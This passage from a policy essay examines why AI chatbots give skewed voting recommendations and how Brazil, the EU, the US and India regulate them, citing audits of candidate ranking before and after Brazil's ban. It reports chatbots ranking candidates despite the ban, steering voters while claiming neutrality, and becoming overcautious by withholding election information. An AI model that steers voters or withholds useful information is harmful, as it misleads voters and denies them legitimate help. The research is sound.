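Outdated training data better explains the Hungarian results. Tisza became a major party only in 2024, so a model trained mostly on older text would have much less information about it than about Fidesz. GMX reports that 96% of the chatbots' answers mentioned parties that were not on the national ballot. Gemini also seems to have had trouble connecting Tisza to the right positions. It mentioned the party in seven of ten answers to the Tisza profile but named it as the best match only once. Models can have trouble placing established parties too. *Hi Gemini* cites research by Batzner and colleagues in which models had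 difficulty reproducing German parties' own answers to the Wahl-O-Mat.

Dutch chatbots also overlooked the CDA and the SGP, which are decades old, so old training data does not explain those omissions. Denmark is an even clearer counterexample, because the Moderates and the Denmark Democrats both first entered parliament in 2022, yet the chatbots recommended one too often and some never put the other first.

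Answers also vary between runs and from month to month. Kulp (2025) describes an MIT project that asked a dozen models 12,000 questions about the 2024 American election almost every day, and found that the traits the models associated with the candidates shifted over time. This means two voters with identical views may get different advice, but it doesn't explain why the errors favour particular parties. A chatbot that picked at random among 15 Dutch parties would choose one of the two favourites about 13% of the time, rather than the observed 56%.

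The model may also use a different rule for matching. The German formula follows what political scientists call *proximity* logic, in which the best party is the nearest one. Under *directional* logic, the best party is the one that pushes hardest on the voter's side of an issue. Take a voter at 8 on an immigration scale from 1 to 11, where 6 is neutral and higher numbers mean stricter limits. A conservative party stands at 8 and a far-right party at 11. Proximity favours the conservatives, whose distance is 0 against 3. Directional logic multiplies the voter's distance from neutral by the party's:

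conservatives: (8 − 6) × (8 − 6) = 4

far right: (8 − 6) × (11 − 6) = 10

It therefore favours the far right. *Hi Gemini* mentions this as one possible cause of the surplus of AfD recommendations. This explanation would also fit the results for Denmark's Red–Green Alliance and Liberal Alliance, but not those for the Moderates or for the German voters whom Gemini sent from Die Linke to the Social Democrats.

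Outdated knowledge probably caused most of the errors in Hungary, while a mixture of the parties' fame and a crude matching rule seems more likely in the Netherlands and Germany. Fairly simple experiments could separate these causes. If the errors disappeared when researchers put the parties' official positions in the prompt, the cause would be outdated knowledge. If they remained but disappeared when the parties were called A, B and C, the cause would be fame. Errors that remained after both changes would point to the matching rule.

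The remedy depends on whether the chatbot lacks knowledge of the parties or matches voters to them badly. A provider could fix missing knowledge before an election by having the chatbot consult current manifestos. Wahl.Chat, which researchers launched for the German election of 2025, works from party manifestos and tells the user when they don't cover a question. Even perfect sources wouldn't correct a faulty matching rule, and the obvious fix would be to replace it with a published formula. The Dutch authority wants providers to stop their chatbots giving voting advice at all, but the Hungarian results show that a chatbot can decline to recommend a party and still steer the voter towards one.

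### What simulated voters leave out

Few real voters paste 30 opinions into a chatbot and accept the first reply. Johnson talked for hours, changed the subject and explained his voting history. The Los Angeles voter got Claude's advice after refining her question. A person who leaves out an issue, or mentions a party she dislikes, gives the chatbot quite different information from a tidy profile. The chatbot may also draw on earlier conversations, which the Hungarian researchers deliberately excluded by using clean sessions.

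Real conversations could produce better or worse advice than the audits suggest. A Tisza supporter would surely notice that the country's main opposition party was missing and ask about it. But Rafael Batista, who studies AI's effects on society at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot may pick information that reinforces a person's existing view, leaving them more confident but not better informed. An audit that gives each profile only one turn can't detect this.

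Simulated voters also can't ignore advice. Macdonald (2026) describes experiments in which Semra Sevi and colleagues invited nearly 2,900 real voters under 35, none attached to a party, to talk to a voting advice chatbot. The experiments found large effects on the voters' knowledge. But the chatbot was built to give voting advice, so the results don't show how people respond to a wrong recommendation from ChatGPT.

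Usage logs would show some things that audits can't, and outsiders already have some rough data on usage. Evertune's *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms* draws on a panel of real conversations. It reports that in August 2026 there were roughly 650,000 prompts a week about Republicans or Democrats, but only about 40,000 about the midterms. Between 70% and 85% of the people asking used ChatGPT. The figures come from a commercial company, and a count of prompts doesn't distinguish a student's essay question from a request for advice.

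A provider could count how many people ask for a recommendation, how often the chatbot names a party, and how often users press on after a refusal. It could then estimate the number of misdirected votes:

misdirected votes = people who ask about the election × share who ask for a recommendation × share who get one × share of recommendations that are wrong × share who follow them

Suppose a million Dutch voters ask a chatbot about an election, 20% of them ask for a recommendation, and half of those get one. If 40% of the recommendations are wrong and 5% of the people who receive a wrong one follow it, 2,000 votes are misdirected. A seat in the Dutch parliament takes about 70,000 votes. If all million voters asked for a recommendation and got one, and half followed it, 200,000 votes would be misdirected at the same error rate, or nearly three seats.

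The audits estimate only the error rate, and only for invented users. Logs would supply the earlier figures and a realistic set of questions for measuring the error rate again. They would not show who followed the advice, because a provider doesn't know how its users vote. To find out, researchers would have to ask volunteers to share their conversations and then, after the election, say how they voted.

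## Whether election law can govern a chatbot's answers

In March 2026, seven months before a general election, Brazil's Superior Electoral Court banned chatbots from recommending candidates, without first finding out how many votes they misdirect. Researchers tested the main chatbots before and after the ban, so Brazil provides the best evidence so far on whether a law can change what a chatbot tells voters. The European Union instead requires the largest services to look for risks to elections. In the United States, the Constitution leaves little room for a ban like Brazil's.

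### What Brazil banned

The ban is in Resolution 23.755, which amended the court's rules on election propaganda. Companies that offer AI systems may not let them rank, recommend, suggest or prioritise candidates, campaigns or parties. The systems may not give opinions, recommend a vote, or favour or disfavour anyone in the election, directly or indirectly. These restrictions apply even when the user asks. Other clauses cover sexual images of candidates and political violence against women.

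Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues (2026), in *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet*, welcomed the ban, which several of their organisations had called for. One of their reasons was that chatbots answer people in private. They also cited a 2025 survey in which 9.7% of Brazilians, and 13.3% of those aged 25 to 34, used chatbots as a source of information.

*Como as IAs recomendam voto nas eleições de 2026?* (2026), a report by the Rio de Janeiro research institute ITS Rio, says the four verbs in the first clause are unclear. "Recommend" is plain enough, but a chatbot could "prioritise" a candidate by calling her the best or merely by naming her first. Because every list has to start with someone, a chatbot could hardly answer "Who is running for president?" under the strictest reading.

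The resolution sets no specific penalty. A Brazilian election lawyer says in AFP's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026) that the court could order a daily fine, but the amount isn't set in advance and a company could challenge it. In Courthouse News' *Brazil court bans AI chatbots from offering election advice*, another lawyer, Fernando Neisser, says the court can spell out how election law applies but can't create a new offence or penalty by resolution. The law professor Ana Paula de Barcellos calls AI in campaigns "largely uncharted territory", because no statute clearly covers it.

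The court has strong practical powers, but they suit posts that stay online better than chatbot answers. It has suspended accounts and entire platforms, and Neisser says it can get content taken down within an hour or two. But by the time a judge sees a chatbot's answer, the voter has already read it, and the next voter may get a different one.

Voters do not elect any of the court's seven members. Neisser told Courthouse News that Brazil put judges in charge of elections in 1932 because legislators had a direct interest in the results. The court is therefore close to the independent electoral body that supporters of local rules want. It is harder to argue that Brazilians authorised this rule through their parliament, although the court held a public consultation and hearings before adopting it.

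### Ranking before and after the ban

In March, shortly before the court published the resolution, ITS Rio questioned seven chatbots, using a new free account on each and a new conversation for every question. It asked, among other things, who would make the best president, who would make the best governor in each of five states, and which presidential candidate was best on crime, health or the economy. Six of the seven ranked candidates in at least some of their answers.

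A few weeks after the ban, AFP reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini who the best candidates were, and all three ranked them. ChatGPT concluded that the "technically" best options were Tarcísio de Freitas and Romeu Zema, though Freitas had already ruled out running. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva ranked between second and fifth. His main rival, Flávio Bolsonaro, ranked last or did not appear. These answers broke the rule under any interpretation. OpenAI told AFP that it trains ChatGPT not to favour candidates and was still refining its models.

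In May the researchers repeated their test. ITS Rio's *Boca de IA* (2026) gives the share of answers in which each chatbot ranked candidates:

| Chatbot | March, before the ban | May, after the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% |
| Grok | 100% | 82% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% |
| Average | 66% | 78% |

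Ranking became more common after the court banned it, but Meta AI accounts for the whole increase. Excluding Meta AI, the average fell slightly, from 77% to 74%. In March, Meta AI declined almost every political question. Meta replaced the model in early April, which ITS Rio suggests may explain the reversal. If so, one company's routine update removed a safeguard that existed before any law required it.

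The samples were also small. Almost all the percentages are multiples of one eleventh, so each is probably based on eleven answers. ChatGPT's rise from 82% to 91% would then come from a single answer. The six chatbots other than Meta AI would have ranked candidates in about 51 of 66 answers in March and 49 in May, almost no change. The test shows no sign that the ban had changed the chatbots' behaviour within two months, but it is too small to rule out a modest effect.

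ITS Rio counted any ordering of candidates as ranking, whatever the criterion, so the category covers very different answers. On crime, Grok offered a "practical recommendation" to consider Ronaldo Caiado for his record of reducing violence. When asked who would be the best governor of São Paulo, Perplexity replied that Freitas was the strongest name and cited his odds on Polymarket, a foreign betting site. In April, Brazil had banned betting on elections. Claude said it would be inappropriate to name a best president, then listed the leading candidates with their poll results.

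In March, Claude had answered the same question without naming any candidate. Its May answer was worse by the researchers' measure but more useful to a voter who wanted to know who was running. DeepSeek changed in the opposite direction, showing how a chatbot can comply with a broad ban by telling people less. It more often declined to recommend anyone and sent users to the electoral court's website, while the share of its answers that cited the press or opinion polls fell from 100% to 42%.

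### OpenAI's compliance plan

A further order from the court required companies to file compliance plans by 16 August, seven weeks before the first round. OpenAI's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026) is the public version of its plan. The order calls for technical safeguards that stop a chatbot from favouring candidates or recommending a vote. In response, OpenAI mainly cites measures it already uses worldwide: its Model Spec, its usage policies, software that flags forbidden requests, and staff who review reports. The plan describes these as several layers of protection, not a single filter made for elections.

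The order also asks each company to list the changes it has made to its terms to comply, with the new wording and the date. OpenAI lists none and replies that its existing documents contain the relevant restrictions. Little else in the plan is specific to Brazil, apart from the Associated Press vote counts and a statement that the help OpenAI normally allows campaigns, such as editing a speech, must comply with Brazilian election law.

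OpenAI's worldwide rules are similar to Brazil's, but they allow exceptions that Brazil's ban does not. An explicit instruction can override the Model Spec's default of objectivity, and the company's bias test allows a one-sided answer if the user asked for one. If a Brazilian tells ChatGPT to stop hedging and pick a candidate, the two sets of rules may require different answers. OpenAI says only that its safeguards may lead ChatGPT to refuse or reply more neutrally.

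A provider could close this gap by adding a sentence to the system prompt for users in Brazil telling the chatbot not to pick a candidate even on request. The public version of the plan mentions no such instruction. João Victor Archegas, a researcher at ITS Rio, told Courthouse News that the rules could force structural changes, since it is hard to create a separate version of a model just for an election. That is true of retraining, which a system prompt instruction doesn't require.

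Much of the testing in the plan also addresses attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. OpenAI reports using more than 700,000 hours of computing time on automated attacks of this kind against a recent model. Voters in AFP's test would not have needed to trick a model, because they could simply ask who was best. For evidence on ordinary political answers, the plan relies on OpenAI's general bias test, with results from its GPT-5 models. None of that test's criteria covers the order in which an answer names people.

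The court's order separates what the public may see from what only the court may see, and the public part is supposed to include an overall indicator of results for each measure. OpenAI's public version marks the monitoring and evidence column as restricted for every AI safeguard, along with the entire table of election risks. Details of how a company detects abuse would help people evade detection, so there is a reason to keep them secret. That reason doesn't apply to figures on how often the chatbot makes forbidden recommendations, and without them a Brazilian party can't judge whether the safeguards work.

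OpenAI's plan is also narrow in scope. It excludes apps that other companies build on OpenAI's models. If an outside app inside ChatGPT shows a ranking of candidates, OpenAI holds the app's source responsible, though the user sees the ranking in the same window. OpenAI also argues that several parts of the order do not apply to ChatGPT, including those on networks of fake accounts, political advertising and recommendation systems. That is mostly reasonable, because the court wrote those parts with social networks in mind. Without them, much of the regulation of ChatGPT depends on the order's article on AI systems.

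Complaints are another weak point. Parties can use a web form, and the court can send orders through an online portal once it has opened an account. Both must identify the content they object to. A candidate can identify a defamatory post, but she never sees the private conversations in which a chatbot has described her.

### The election and its aftermath

The federal prosecution service also placed ITS Rio's May report in one of its case files, and in September the electoral prosecutor was conducting an inquiry. On 2 October, two days before the first round, *IAs evitam indicar voto, mas Lula aparece antes de Flávio Bolsonaro* (Caparroz, 2026) reported a survey of chatbots by the Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV), a Brazilian university. The chatbots avoided recommending a vote, but Lula's name appeared first in 98.7% of the answers that mentioned both him and Flávio Bolsonaro.

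According to Caparroz, naming Lula first was not a sign of political preference. Lula could have come first for any of several innocent reasons. He was the sitting president, he led most of the first-round polls that chatbots had quoted in May, and his party's ballot number is 13, while Bolsonaro's is 22. Alphabetical order doesn't explain it, because Bolsonaro would come first by first name, surname or party. Researchers could separate the explanations by asking about a state where a challenger led the governor in the polls. If chatbots named the challenger first, they would be following the polls rather than incumbency.

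The order of candidates' names can affect votes even when it has an innocent cause. California decides the order of names on its ballots by lottery, which let the political scientists Daniel Ho and Kosuke Imai measure the advantage of being listed first. They found that it helped mainly minor-party and non-partisan candidates in general elections, but also helped major candidates in primaries. Lula and Bolsonaro were so well known that the order of their names probably mattered little. Leaving candidates out may matter more. In May, ITS Rio found that few chatbots mentioned Samara Martins, Hertz Dias or Rui Costa Pimenta, all low in the polls.

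The FGV result shows that compliance with the ban depends on what "prioritise" means. The chatbots were complying by October if it means recommending someone, but if it includes naming someone first, they were breaking the rule in nearly every answer that mentioned both men. The survey doesn't prove that the ban worked, because it counted recommendations while the May test counted any ordering, and because companies were revising their models for other reasons.

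Companies must send the court a consolidated report by 19 December, eight weeks after the 25 October runoff. This report, which OpenAI's plan listed as still to come, will be the main official account of how the safeguards performed. The order also provides a faster check by requiring a company to update its plan within 48 hours of a substantial change in its features or risks. If a company regarded a new model as such a change, the court would learn of a reversal like Meta AI's within days, rather than from a research institute's next report.

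### Three European laws

The EU has no rule against a chatbot recommending a party. The main EU law that applies is the Digital Services Act, under which the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. The heaviest duties start in about January 2027, four months after the Commission notifies OpenAI. At least once a year, OpenAI will have to assess whether its service has "actual or foreseeable negative effects" on elections and take reasonable steps to reduce them. An independent auditor has to check OpenAI's compliance every year, and the Commission can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

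The Act does not define a neutral answer or make a political leaning illegal in itself. But in 2025 the Dutch regulator found chatbots repeatedly failing to name a major party, and a provider that knows its chatbot has a leaning like this could be in breach if it does nothing. The Act does not require officials to approve individual answers, although the Commission still has to decide whether a company has done enough.

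Researchers may gain the most. Once a national authority has vetted them, they can request data that a company doesn't publish if they need it to study one of the risks the Act covers. They could ask how many people request voting advice and how often ChatGPT names a party in reply. Outsiders have so far had to guess at both figures. Privacy and trade secrets will limit what researchers receive, and political conversations are especially sensitive, so researchers are more likely to get counts than transcripts.

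The Commission designated the first group of large services in April 2023, and their first public audit reports appeared in November 2024. At the same pace, ChatGPT's first report would appear in spring 2028, about a year after the French presidential election due in 2027. Companies may remove confidential information from the published versions.

It is less clear whether the Act covers chat without web search. The Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. ChatGPT does this when it looks something up online, but not when it answers entirely from what it learned in training. OpenAI's published user figures cover only ChatGPT's search feature. On a narrow reading, the duties would apply to an answer about a party's tax plan only if the model searched the web for it.

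It would be odd for the rules to cover only answers that use search, since answers from memory are more likely to be out of date. That could reward a company for switching search off on political questions. There is a reasonable case for a wider reading, because the risk assessment has to cover a service's related systems, including its algorithms, and the same model writes both kinds of answer.

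The EU's AI Act seems at first to fit chatbots better. It classes as high-risk any AI system "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election or referendum" or how people vote. Providers must manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and register the system in a public database. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027.

A general chatbot probably falls outside this category, because the Act defines a system's intended purpose by the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. OpenAI presents ChatGPT as a general assistant and forbids its use for mass campaign messages. A campaign that built a persuasion chatbot on the same model would be covered, because it would have given the system a new purpose. The category therefore applies to directed persuasion but largely does not cover default influence. It could put a heavier burden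 on a specialised voting adviser with published sources than on ChatGPT, if a regulator decided that advising voters counts as influencing them.

Providers of the most capable general models have separate duties to assess large-scale risks. Under the code of practice for those duties, these risks include harmful manipulation. This means deliberately distorting people's beliefs or behaviour through persuasion or deception, so an unintended political leaning would not normally count.

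The third law is the regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 2025. It requires labels that identify an advertisement's sponsor, restricts the use of personal data to target people, and bars sponsors from outside the EU in the three months before a vote. It covers messages from political actors, and messages that are both likely and designed to influence a vote, normally when somebody pays for them or produces them as part of a campaign. It doesn't cover a chatbot's ordinary answer to a voter's question. A party that paid for a favourable mention in a chatbot would have to follow the regulation, but ChatGPT's advertising rules already prohibit political advertisements, as OpenAI notes in its plan.

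The Digital Services Act is the only one of the three that substantially covers the answer a chatbot gives a German voter who asks which party fits her views.

### The United States and India

An American version of Brazil's ban would probably fail in court. In 1966 the Supreme Court ruled that Alabama could not punish a newspaper editor for publishing an election-day editorial that urged readers to vote a particular way. The Court said it was hard to imagine a more obvious violation of press freedom. Judges have not settled whether a chatbot's output has the same protection as an editorial, but a law against recommending candidates would restrict political speech because of its content, which American courts rarely allow. In 2025 a federal judge struck down, on free-speech grounds, a California law against deceptive election deepfakes, even though such videos are easier to condemn than honest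 advice.

States have more room to protect the voting process. The Supreme Court said in 2018 that they may ban messages intended to mislead people about voting requirements and procedures. That exception would cover a campaign that deliberately misleads voters, but not a chatbot that gives the wrong registration deadline by accident, and accidental errors are the most common kind for chatbots. Consumer law is another option, because the Constitution doesn't protect false advertising. A company that promised neutral answers while knowing that its model leaned politically could face a claim for deceiving its customers, but consumer law wouldn't require companies to make that promise. The federal order on neutral AI doesn't fill this gap, because it covers only what agencies buy.

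India shows how a vague rule can work in a government's favour. In February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and it replied that some experts had described his policies that way. A minister accused Google of breaking Indian law. In March, weeks before a general election in which Modi sought a third term, the technology ministry told platforms in an advisory to make sure their AI models did not permit bias or threaten the integrity of the electoral process.

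The advisory did not define bias, and lawyers doubted that it was binding. In the first version, the ministry also told companies to get the government's permission before offering unreliable models, but it dropped this demand two weeks later. Google stopped Gemini from answering many questions about the election. It said it was being cautious, and it was introducing similar limits elsewhere, so the advisory may not have been the cause. The dispute had begun with an unflattering answer about the head of the government, but the limits meant that Indian voters could get less information from Gemini about all the parties.

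The Brazilian court is better placed than a ministry, since its judges are not running for office. But its rule is vague in some of the same ways. It forbids "disfavouring" a candidate indirectly, which a true statement can do. In May, Claude told a user that the courts had barred Jair Bolsonaro, the former president and Flávio's father, from standing for office. That was true and useful, but a cautious lawyer might still advise the company to leave such facts out.

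### What regulators can check

Outsiders can check for an explicit recommendation without any help from the provider. Seven free accounts and a dozen questions were enough for ITS Rio to find that most chatbots ranked candidates. Proving that a chatbot complies takes more work. If *r* is the highest failure rate a regulator will accept, the number of consecutive clean answers it needs for 95% confidence is

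*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *r*)

Ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes about 300 clean answers. The eleven clean answers Meta AI gave in March only rule out rates above about 24%. Asking 300 questions costs almost nothing, so a court could run such a test every week, and again whenever a company changed its model. The test would still not cover long conversations, or cases where the chatbot has stored a user's politics from earlier ones.

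Order is even easier to check. If a chatbot put two candidates in random order, the chance that a given candidate would come first in all 20 of 20 answers is about one in a million. A rule could require random order, or an official order such as the ballot number, and any journalist could verify it. Journalists could also check for omissions, because the electoral court publishes the list of candidates. In a race with a dozen candidates, though, a random list may begin with someone hardly anybody supports, and a complete list takes up space that could have gone to the candidates' policies.

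Framing is the hardest part of a chatbot's answer to regulate. In AFP's test, chatbots praised Lula's "vast experience" and criticised his "advanced age". Lula is 80, and an answer could include either remark without making a factual error, ranking the candidates or recommending one. A regulator would need people from rival parties to judge such answers, and they would often disagree. Risk assessments can at least make a company look for patterns across thousands of answers. But the company chooses the method, and an auditor may confirm that it followed its own procedure without checking whether the result was fair. Parts of OpenAI's Brazilian plan are redacted, which suggests that the public might see little of these assessments.

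Anyone can test compliance with Brazil's ban, but a court that read it strictly would treat a helpful summary of the polls as the same offence as an outright endorsement. The European duty to assess risks allows for such differences, but the public has to trust the Commission and the auditors to look for the right things. Neither rule does much about subtly slanted wording in an answer.

Brazil's ban also prevents chatbots from helping in the contests where voters most need help. In 2022 more than a thousand people ran for São Paulo's 70 seats in the lower house of Congress. No chatbot could describe them all, and any answer that named a few would prioritise them. A chatbot could instead use an open formula to compare a voter's views with the candidates' published positions, as voting advice applications do. But because the ban applies even when the user asks, it appears to forbid this too,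 so the chatbot could lawfully only refer the voter to the official list of candidates.
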